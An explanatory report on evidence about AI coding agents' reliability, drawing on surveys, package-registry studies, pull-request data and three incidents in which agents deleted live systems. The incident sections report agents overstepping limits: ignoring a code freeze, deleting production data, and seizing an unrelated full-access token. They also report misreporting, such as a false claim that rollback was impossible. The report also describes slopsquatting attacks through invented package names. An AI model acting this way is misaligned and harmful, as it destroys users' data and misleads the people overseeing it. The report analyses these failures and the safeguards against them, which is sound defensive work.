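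Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long respondents had used agents. The adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Developers of safety-critical systems (those whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm) also reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

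These answers don't show that the approvals were mistakes. A developer who has seen the same harmless command a hundred times has little reason to study it again. The survey also did not ask which actions people had approved in advance through their settings. Some developers may prefer to watch the agent and stop it when something looks wrong. Wu and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. Unlike the survey, that analysis does not rely on self-reports.

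Watching an agent works only for actions that take long enough to interrupt or that the developer can undo. Watching seems to help mainly by keeping the agent on course. In the survey, 65% of respondents said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command, though such commands may be rarer than misunderstandings. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate computers. The choice of method had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on how well they corrected them. This suggests that restricting what an agent can do is more promising than asking people to judge each request better.

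In the survey, 57% of developers wanted the agent to pause and ask for guidance when instructions were ambiguous. Baumann and colleagues found that agents such as Claude Code asked a clarifying question in only 3% of turns in the public session logs. It is unclear how many of the other turns called for a question, but developers pushed back after about half of their prompts in those logs, and asking first might have avoided some of these corrections.

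The sample did not represent all developers. Respondents volunteered, and nearly two-thirds lived in the United States. The researchers also discarded most of the 583 submissions, including 251 completed suspiciously fast. The main results pointed in the same direction for both recruitment methods, which is somewhat reassuring. But people who had given up on agents, perhaps because of bad experiences, did not take part.

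### Surveys of trust and of outages

Larger surveys show that many developers use AI tools without trusting them. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to, according to *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025). More of them distrusted the output (46%) than trusted it (33%). Wu and colleagues report that 31% of developers in that survey used agents, as did 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

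Developers who distrust coding agents in general may still not check a particular claim. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues knew the automatic checks were incomplete, but they still missed most of the silent faults. The level of trust also doesn't show how reliable the tools are. Trust can fall because the tools make more mistakes, because people use them for harder work, or because people have learned to notice mistakes they once missed.

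Surveys by companies with a commercial interest in the results need particular care. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of engineering leaders said their organization had suffered a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The survey came from Undo, which sells debugging software and would benefit if companies worried about bugs in AI-written code. It covered 300 senior leaders at large American and British companies that develop critical software on complex codebases, in July and August 2026. The article's summary refers to "four in five organizations" without mentioning that the survey was restricted to large companies of this kind. The question also covered any production incident, not only outages, and left leaders to judge whether AI was involved.

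Even if every answer is accurate, the 81% is weak evidence of how often AI-written code fails, because large companies make so many changes. Suppose a company puts 10,000 AI-assisted changes into production in six months, and one in 6,000 causes an incident. The chance of at least one incident is 1 − (1 − 1/6,000)^10,000, or 81%. A company that made only 100 such changes would have the same chance if about 1.6% of them caused incidents. The survey result is consistent with either rate, although the second is about 100 times the first. Judging whether AI made matters worse would also require the failure rate for code that people wrote without it and the severity of the incidents.

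Some of the survey's other figures were even harder for respondents to estimate. The leaders estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it, and that their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week on debugging and 9.8 on producing code. Few managers could observe either directly. METR (2026) runs surveys because they are cheap and cover questions that are hard to study otherwise, but it considers people's difficulty in answering complex quantitative questions the method's most serious weakness. In its report, Undo recommends that companies track defect rates and the time they take to resolve problems, which they can measure from their records instead of relying on impressions.

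## Evidence from code repositories and package registries

Code repositories and package registries record what happens to code after a session ends, without relying on anyone's memory. A repository shows whether the team merged a change, who reviewed it and whether somebody later reverted it. A registry, the public store from which developers install packages, shows whether a package exists and when its owner published it. These records cover far more work than any experiment. But a fault appears in them only if somebody found it, and they often don't show whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

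### Packages that models invent

When a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, the installation usually fails. However, PyPI and npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript, let anyone with an email address publish under an unused name. If an attacker has registered the invented name, the installation succeeds and can run the attacker's code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. An agent can install such a package before anyone has read its name.

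In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured how often models invent packages. They had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples from Stack Overflow questions and tasks based on descriptions of popular packages. They collected package names from the install commands in the answers and also asked each model which packages its code needed. They checked each name against the full package lists of PyPI and npm. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% were for packages that didn't exist. The average was 5.2% for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7% for open models.

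Many of these errors were repeatable. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. A recurring name is more useful to an attacker, and a developer can't rely on asking the same question again to catch the error.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. They invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.63%, which was no better than GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% two years earlier. The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, invented 4.8%, far below the 2024 average for open models. These comparisons are approximate because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements instead of asking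 the models for lists. Stronger models have appeared since the test in April 2026.

These errors are easy to overcount. Earlier versions of Churilov's single-author preprint reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, but they relied on outdated package lists. They also counted some correct code as wrong, because a Python package can have a different name from the module that a program imports. For the current version, Churilov checked every name against the live registries twice, using two methods, which lowered each model's rate by about a fifth.

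Small models still invent packages much more often than leading models do. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models in four programming languages. A DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39% of the packages it named. A version about five times as large invented 13% in Python but 45% in Rust, a less widely used language. The rates for leading models therefore may not apply to teams that run a small model on their own machines.

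Churilov tested models that answered from memory, and notes that an agent able to look up packages might not make these errors. But Spracklen and colleagues point out that a lookup shows only that a package exists, and it may exist because an attacker registered the name.

### From invented names to attacks

Churilov also found that, about six months later, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%. At least one of the packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and researchers sometimes register such names to keep attackers from using them.

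Churilov mistakenly published the list of names that all five models invented, which would be the most useful ones to an attacker. This created an accidental test of whether publishing such names makes people more likely to register them. Somebody registered one of the 104 names on the current version of that list and 24 of the 2,178 other names, or about 1% of each group. With so few registrations, the study could have detected only a very large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%. The models also suggested at least 23 package names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

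Two harmless cases show that people and agents try to install invented packages. The researcher Bar Lanyado published a test package under a name that models kept suggesting, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months, according to Willison in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. Aikido, a company that sells security software, reports that Alibaba had copied the faulty install command for that package into the instructions for one of its public projects. In January 2026, an Aikido researcher registered react-codeshift, another name invented by a model. The name had spread to 237 repositories through copied instruction files for agents, and agents' tools were trying to install it, according to the developer site DZone.

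Evidence of real attacks is harder to interpret. Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* describes PhantomRaven, a malware campaign that the security company Koi Security exposed in October 2025 and linked to slopsquatting because of the packages' names. The names alone don't prove that a model sent anyone to the packages, since people misremember names too. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in July 2026 researchers used invented names to make popular AI assistants run an outsider's code, but this was a demonstration, not an attack on real users. It shows that the method works, but neither case shows how often the method has harmed anyone.

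### Which pull requests projects merge

Most changes by agents involve no invented package, and for those the simplest measure is whether the project accepted the work. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, examined 33,596 pull requests that five agents had submitted to popular GitHub projects. The projects merged 71.5% of them.

| Agent | Pull requests | Share merged |
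|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% |

Codex submitted almost two-thirds of the pull requests, so its results largely determine the overall figure. Projects merged only 51% of those from the other four agents. The merge rate also varied by type of work: 84% for documentation changes, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for attempts to make a program faster.

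Pull requests can be rejected for reasons other than faulty code. Ehsani and colleagues looked for the main reason for rejection in a sample of 600 rejected pull requests, 562 of which were still available. In 228 cases, nobody had meaningfully reviewed the change before it was closed. Another 142 duplicated work in other pull requests, and 99 failed the project's automatic checks. Reviewers had found the code incorrect or incomplete in only 34 cases, or 6%. The number of faulty changes could be much higher, because nobody had looked closely at the largest group.

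Other studies reach partly different conclusions from overlapping data. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) covers 8,106 bug fixes, the same number as in Ehsani and colleagues' data. Both teams used AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests, so their results don't confirm each other independently. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) uses the same collection to compare 64 possible influences on whether maintainers merge a change. Characteristics of the submitter mattered most, for people's pull requests as well as agents'. Maintainers may therefore merge a change partly because they trust the person behind it.

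A merge also does not show that anybody checked the code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. By contrast, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests with no trace of AI. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active contributors may have caused it. The amount of review evidently varies widely between groups of projects, so a merge rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the projects review code.

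Some of the findings favor agents. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), projects merged pull requests from all five agents it studied faster, on average, than those written by people. Four of the five agents also received more comments per pull request than people did, so the speed wasn't simply due to reviewers ignoring the work. One possible explanation is that developers give agents smaller, better-defined tasks.

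### Twice the output at one company

Company records can show what happens when agents write most of the code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced a target in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

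| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with an automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

Output per active developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and estimated that AI had raised output by 46%. Two other methods gave smaller average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate a benefit that grows as developers use the tools more.

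Developers don't appear to have created the extra pull requests just to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas dividing the same work into smaller pieces would have shrunk it. The number of new features and bug fixes also grew faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

Signs of quality after merging were also fairly good. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the researchers' model implies that each developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests but only 1.4 times as many reverts, so reverts per pull request fell by about 22%. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't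 rule out slower or less visible damage.

Other results are harder to interpret. The number of bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old code or faults that AI had recently introduced. The company also labelled relatively few reverts as AI-authored, but the label identifies who wrote the revert, not the code it removed, so the low number doesn't show that developers reversed AI-authored changes less often.

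The main burden fell on reviewers. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Reviewers responded mostly by approving more changes without comment. After adjustment for size, AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month. This differs from the faster merging in open-source projects, possibly because the company's reviewers were overloaded.

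The company was a favorable place to test AI tools because it didn't limit spending on them and had many new projects. Adopting AI raised developers' output by an average of 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase wasn't statistically significant. A company that mostly maintains old software should expect smaller gains.

### More code than releases

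Merged changes are only an intermediate step towards software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used the public activity and AI-use records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare those who adopted an AI tool with similar developers who had not. Autocomplete tools increased commits by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with agents that work alongside a developer and 180% with agents that work on their own. Releases rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

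Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that still depends on people, such as deciding what to build and whether it is ready. The gap doesn't mean that most of the additional code was faulty. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so more of one can do little to replace the other. For illustration, if the two inputs start with equal weight in economists' standard formula, a 180% rise in AI input with no change in human input raises output by about 24%. Even unlimited AI would raise it by no more than 26%.

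Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps in four large app marketplaces had grown moderately, but total usage had not. These results don't show the large increase in useful software that some people expected from AI. However, new apps can take time to find users, and programs that companies build for their own staff don't appear in marketplaces.

### Security flaws

Because insecure code often works normally, developers can merge and release it and never have a reason to revert it. Laboratory tests avoid this problem because researchers examine the code directly. Spracklen and colleagues cite research in which early code-writing models produced a weakness from a standard list of the most dangerous ones 40% of the time. That figure comes from old models on tasks the researchers chose, and developers might catch some of the weaknesses before release.

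Scans of real commits provide evidence closer to shipped software. Baumann and colleagues scanned public projects and found about four times as many weaknesses per line in vibe-coded work as in code that people wrote alone. But scanners raise false alarms, and a weakness in a program that never goes online may be of no use to an attacker.

A recorded vulnerability in shipped software is stronger evidence that a flaw matters, because somebody found it in a real product and reported it. But an investigator must also trace the faulty lines to their author before attributing the flaw to an agent. The number of vulnerabilities attributed to agents also depends on how much code they write. If agents write 90% of a company's code, about 90% of its vulnerabilities will be in agent-written code even if agents are as careful as people. A useful comparison would divide the number of vulnerabilities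 from each source by the amount of code from that source, in similar projects that attackers and researchers had examined for equally long. Without that information, neither a laboratory rate of 40% nor a growing list of vulnerabilities shows whether agents have made released software less secure.

### Who wrote the code, and who noticed the fault

Comparisons between agents and people depend on knowing which of them wrote the code. *Comprehension Audits* found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of its study period. Its methods found none in early 2024, before agents were in use, so they probably produce few false positives, but they can't detect AI use that leaves no trace. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier to recognize AI-written code from the code itself, and estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United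 States. The two figures cover different code, so comparing them doesn't show how much AI use goes undisclosed.

Undisclosed AI use makes agents and people look more alike than they are. Suppose that 4% of agents' changes are faulty and 2% of people's are. If agents wrote 30% of the changes attributed to people, the fault rate for those changes would be 2.6%, and agents' fault rate would appear to be about 1.5 times people's instead of twice. The same error would understate agents' advantage if they were more reliable.

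Differences in the types of task agents submit can be just as misleading. By Ehsani and colleagues' figures, an agent whose pull requests were 80% documentation and 20% performance improvements would have a merge rate of about 78%. With the proportions reversed, the rate would be about 61%, even though the agent was no worse at either task. The mix of tasks doesn't fully explain Codex's lead, since projects also merged more of its pull requests than other agents' within each of the most common task types. But its bug fixes may have been easier than other agents', or its users may have discarded more bad attempts before opening a pull request.

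Like the rollbacks that Google counted, reverts don't include faults that nobody notices, so the revert rate can stay level while more changes are faulty. Suppose that 4% of changes are faulty, people notice half of the faults, and they revert half of the changes where they notice one. The revert rate is then 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% but people notice only a quarter of the faults, the revert rate is still 1%. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of changes as output grew, so the revert rate could have stayed steady despite such an increase. The steady rate could equally be accurate, if the automatic reviewers caught as much as the people they replaced.

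Rapid growth also lowers the measured revert rate, even if changes fail just as often, because reverts are divided by the number of changes merged in a later, larger month. If a team merges 1,000 changes in March and reverts 20 of them in April, 2% of the March changes failed. But if the team merges 1,500 changes in April, those 20 reverts are 1.3% of that month's total. He et al. acknowledge this effect. A company can avoid it by linking each revert to the change it undoes and counting failures by the month of the original change.

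Some faults take longer to appear than any of these studies allow. If a fault such as the shop's double charges stays hidden for months, the developer who finds it may fix it in a new change instead of reverting the old one, and the fix would appear in the records as an ordinary bug fix. To find out how often this happens, a company would have to trace each serious fault back to the change that caused it and record who or what wrote that change and whether anybody reviewed it.

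## Incidents in which agents damaged live systems

Incident reports can trace a failure to the command that caused it, which repository records rarely allow. In three widely reported cases between July 2025 and April 2026, an agent deleted, or reportedly deleted, part of a live system. The accounts come from customers, suppliers and unnamed employees, several of whom had reason to shift the blame, and no account includes the full session log.

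### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Replit is an online service where people build software by telling an agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent about a week building an app with it. He ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. According to SaaStr, the agent kept making changes despite eleven warnings in capital letters. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and Replit had no way to enforce it.

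At the time, Replit used a single database for both development and the live app, which Lemkin had not realized. When some of the agent's queries returned nothing, it ran commands that deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Why it ran them is unclear. The agent may have treated the database as disposable test data. SaaStr wrote that the agent "panicked", but that word comes from the agent's own later explanation.

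Lemkin announced the deletion on July 18. The agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved state, was impossible. He tried one anyway and wrote on July 19 that it had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The next day he tried to impose another freeze, which the agent also violated.

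The false claim about the rollback could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because if Lemkin had believed it, he would have given up on data he could restore. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it had little basis for any statement about them. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent said. After a deletion, it is safer to stop the agent, since further commands can overwrite recoverable data, and then look for backups without relying on what the agent says about them.

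Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The Stack (2025) was more skeptical of Lemkin, noting that he never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. It also considered "production" too grand a word for a quickly built test project, and pointed out that Replit's introductory guide already said a rollback would reverse database changes. These objections bear on how serious the incident was and how much of it Lemkin could have avoided, but they don't cast doubt on the deletion itself.

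### Separating test data from live data

Within 72 hours, Masad announced that Replit would give each app separate development and production databases. According to Replit's current documentation, apps connect to both through a setting called DATABASE_URL, whose value depends on where the program runs. Code that the agent runs while building an app therefore reaches the development database automatically. The agent can't modify the production database and can read live data only through a read-only copy. Under this setup, the commands that deleted Lemkin's records would have emptied the development database instead.

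When the owner publishes a new version, Replit still applies structural changes in the development database to the live one. If the agent has removed a column, the live database loses that column's data too. Replit therefore flags changes that could remove data, lets the owner test the app on a migrated copy, and waits for approval. The owner still has to read the warning, because Replit drops the data in a renamed column unless somebody confirms that it is a rename.

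An app may also store the address of another database that this protection doesn't cover. Under Replit's older system, copying an app copied its database address as well, so the original and the copy could change the same data. Replit shut down these shared databases in June 2026.

Separating test and live databases slows publishing, and database changes can briefly take the app offline. The separation can also make bugs harder to find. For example, a test database of invented orders might not contain the kind of interrupted payment that makes an online shop charge a customer twice. A read-only copy of the live data helps, but it shows the agent customers' details.

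Separation also doesn't enforce a code freeze. Replit announced a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making any, but SaaStr doubted that this would be a real freeze. To enforce one, Replit would have to withdraw the agent's permission to change files and databases until a person restored it.

### AWS and Kiro, December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and uses internally. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had let Kiro make changes that led to a 13-hour interruption in mid-December. The newspaper's four sources said Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. An environment is the set of servers, settings and connected services that a program runs on.

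The reports don't include the engineers' exact request or any of Kiro's later output. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. Rebuilding from scratch is a sensible way to repair a temporary test environment, because nobody is using it. Kiro may have treated the live environment as if nobody were using it either, but no published evidence confirms this.

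| Point in dispute | Sources in the Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | User error: an engineer had broader permissions than expected |
| Extent | 13 hours without a system that customers use | One cost-tracking service in one region, with no customer inquiries |
| Approval | The engineers didn't need a second person's approval | Kiro asks for authorization by default |
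| Second incident | Another outage, involving the AI tool Amazon Q Developer | It did not affect AWS |

An Amazon spokesperson confirmed the December outage to Reuters. In its public rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in the company. The date of the second event is uncertain, because Reuters' summary puts both outages in December, while GeekWire and The Decoder give that month only for the first.

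TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. The two explanations are compatible, since an agent can choose a destructive repair and succeed only because somebody gave it too much access. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. Excessive permissions do carry that risk, but this doesn't show that an engineer would have been as likely to delete the environment. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures in its statements.

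A later incident at Amazon involved an AI tool that only gave advice. According to CNBC's reporting in Fortune (2026), an internal document in March 2026 cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone removed the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. It said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that Amazon's own systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have.

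### Narrow permissions and a second person's approval

Cloud systems usually grant access through roles, each of which lists the actions its holder may take and the resources those actions may affect. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them and gave them the same permissions. A separate role for Kiro could have let it read logs and restart the service but not delete the environment. The system checks the role after the model produces a command, so the deletion would have failed regardless of what Kiro assumed. The same limit on a person's role would block the deletion if they tried it on bad advice.

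Narrow access roles take time to set up because somebody has to predict what a task will need. When the prediction is wrong, the agent stops and a person has to decide whether to extend its access. If that happens twice a day and each decision takes ten minutes, a team loses 100 minutes in a five-day week. Granting the agent full access in advance avoids these interruptions, which may be why engineers so often do it.

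After the December outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access. Such a rule requires a second authorized person to approve each request before the system grants access. This can catch mistakes that the requester's permissions allow, such as restarting the wrong service. But the reviewer needs to see the exact action and what it will affect, because a request to "repair the billing environment" sounds harmless.

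A second approval slows work more than a narrow role does, especially at night, when the only other qualified person may be asleep. During an outage, the wait can do more harm than the proposed change. A team can limit the delays by requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo and by keeping an emergency route whose use somebody reviews the next day. Fewer requests also give reviewers a better chance of reading each one, which matters because the survey by Wu and colleagues found that developers often approve agents' actions without looking closely.

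### PocketOS, Cursor and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and kept the company's data with the hosting company Railway. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the live system, when it encountered a credential mismatch, meaning that a login or key was not the one the system expected. To fix this, the agent deleted a volume, a unit of storage similar to a disk.

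To do this, the agent searched for an API token, a string of characters that gives a program access to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. A single request from the agent to Railway deleted the volume with the live database in nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The request identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, so a person reading it could not have told whether the data was live.

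| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday, April 24 | The agent deleted PocketOS's live database |
| Saturday, April 25 | Rental companies had customers arriving for cars and no record of their bookings; Crane's post appeared |
| Monday, April 27 | Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data |

Reports give different dates for the deletion, partly because Crane wrote "yesterday afternoon" instead of a date. He also mentioned a Friday afternoon and called April 23 the day before the incident, which puts the deletion on April 24. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the same date.

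Reports also differ on what PocketOS lost. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct the bookings made since then from payment records, calendars and emails. *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) described the data as irretrievable. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) later reported that Railway had recovered it, apparently in full. The lasting loss was therefore mostly time and trust, although the rental companies had worked through a weekend without their records.

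Crane blamed Cursor for failing to enforce its advertised safeguards, and Railway for an unsafe design in which, he wrote, every token had unlimited access. Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, replied for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says that narrower tokens existed but admits that Railway had not made the choice obvious. He lists tokens restricted to one workspace or one project, and a separate login system with more detailed permissions. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But Abdelwahab doesn't say that a project token can allow changes to domains while forbidding deletions, so a project token for the live system might still have permitted it.

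### Confirmation outside the model

PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules. Such rules are part of the prompt, so they make the agent less likely to issue a forbidden command but don't stop the harness from carrying one out. Crane concluded that the service receiving the command has to enforce the rules.

Abdelwahab explains in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* that Railway's server already required an administrator for any destructive change made through the dashboard, and a second login factor if the user had set one up. A request through the API, which programs use, needed only a valid token.

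Crane proposed a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as approval by text message or email. Asking for the volume's name would be weaker, because an agent can look it up and type it. The message should also show what the volume contains and which service uses it, since Crane wouldn't have known what the volume was from its identifier alone. An agent that can read the developer's email could still approve its own request, so the confirmation has to go somewhere the agent can't access.

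Requiring a person to confirm each deletion would mainly delay automated jobs. Abdelwahab notes that continuous integration and deployment scripts have long relied on Railway to carry out authenticated requests immediately. A job that deletes 50 temporary databases every night can't wait for someone to answer 50 text messages. Requiring confirmation only for live data would avoid most of this delay, if the service can identify which data is live.

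Railway also offers a connection designed for agents, with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab claims that this connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but PocketOS's agent didn't use it. When one credential didn't work, the agent found another that did. Restricting one route has little effect if the agent can read a more powerful key elsewhere, so a team also has to keep such keys out of files the agent can open.

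### Delayed deletion and separate backups

A service can also delay carrying out a deletion request. When somebody deletes a volume through Railway's dashboard, the system schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails the administrators. It then erases the data at the scheduled time unless someone cancels the deletion.

The API had no such delay. After another customer's volume disappeared on April 13, a Railway employee explained on the company's support forum that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API after the PocketOS incident. Crane contacted the company within ten minutes of the deletion, so the delay would have given him plenty of time to cancel it.

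Delaying deletion barely slows anyone's work, because the person who requested it can work on something else. The company pays for storage a little longer, and it needs a faster route for data that it must erase at once, such as a leaked password file. But the delay only helps if someone notices the mistake before it ends. If an agent deletes an old archive on a Friday afternoon and nobody checks until Monday, 48 hours is too short. A delay on deleting volumes also doesn't help when an agent deletes records inside a database, as Replit's agent did.

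Backups cover those cases if the same mistake can't destroy them. Crane quotes Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab replies that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. He doesn't say which copy Railway used to restore the data. Either way, PocketOS needed Railway's help to restore it and had to wait about three days.

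The age of the last backup determines how much work a deletion destroys. Restoring last night's copy loses at most a day, whereas Crane's backup was missing three months of data. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes a system that continuously copies the database's log of every change to separate storage, so a developer can rebuild the database as it stood just before the deletion. Replit's *Data recovery* describes a similar restore for live databases, with seven days of history on one of its plans.

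Railway's guide also warns that "a backup you have never restored is unverified", and recommends practicing a restore before an emergency. Practicing restores takes staff time and the extra copies cost money, but neither slows the agent down, so separate backups are among the easiest controls to justify, even for a team that wants its agents to work without interruption.

A backup in a different account with different keys is safer still, because a token for the whole account may be able to delete every copy in it. Some organizations also keep a backup with a second company. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets, and only a backup with another provider saved the data, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). No coding agent was involved in that deletion. In May 2026, less than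 four weeks after the PocketOS deletion, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account, which took Railway offline.

### Why a "confession" is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain why it had acted as it did. The agent produced a list of failures, including "I guessed instead of verifying", and quoted a rule against destructive commands. Crane presented this as "the agent on the record". Replit's agent similarly described its deletion as a "catastrophic failure on my part".

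The model generates such a statement, like any other message, to fit the conversation so far. That conversation includes the rules, the destructive command and an upset user's question, so an apology that lists the broken rules fits well regardless of why the agent ran the command. Live Science adds that earlier studies found agents can produce answers meant to please the user.

Parts of a confession can still be true, and the session log can confirm some of them. The log would show whether anybody had asked for the deletion and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation first, but it can't confirm that a guess about staging caused the command. Text the model produced before the deletion, such as a plan that called the volume "staging", would be better evidence of the cause because hindsight could not have shaped it. But even a plan may not state what determined the model's output.

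The Replit case shows how unreliable these statements can be. The agent said it had destroyed "months of work", although Lemkin had been using Replit for about a week. It also said recovery was impossible. Since the agent gave false information about the consequences of the deletion, its explanation of the cause, "I panicked", may be unreliable too.

Researchers could investigate the cause by restoring the session to just before the deletion and running it many times with one detail changed. For PocketOS, they might label the volume "production", remove the token from the file or correct the credential. If deletions became much rarer with the label, that would be evidence that the missing label contributed. The experiment would need the full log, the same model and a harmless copy of the system.

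### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

The three cases cannot show how often agents damage live systems, because they reveal neither the total number of damaging actions nor the number of opportunities for them. Lemkin and Crane published their own stories, and the AWS outage became public only when employees spoke to a newspaper two months later. The three cases would represent 30 incidents if one in ten becomes public, or 3,000 if one in a thousand does. The total number of commands that agents ran on live systems in those months is just as uncertain. Hard-to-reverse damage was rare in the public session logs that Tang and colleagues studied, but those logs came from volunteers.

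Incident registers don't solve this problem, because they depend largely on the same news reports. They can also preserve early mistakes. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* has an AI-generated summary that mentions a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. But the 30 hours in Crane's post was how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data, and Railway later recovered it.

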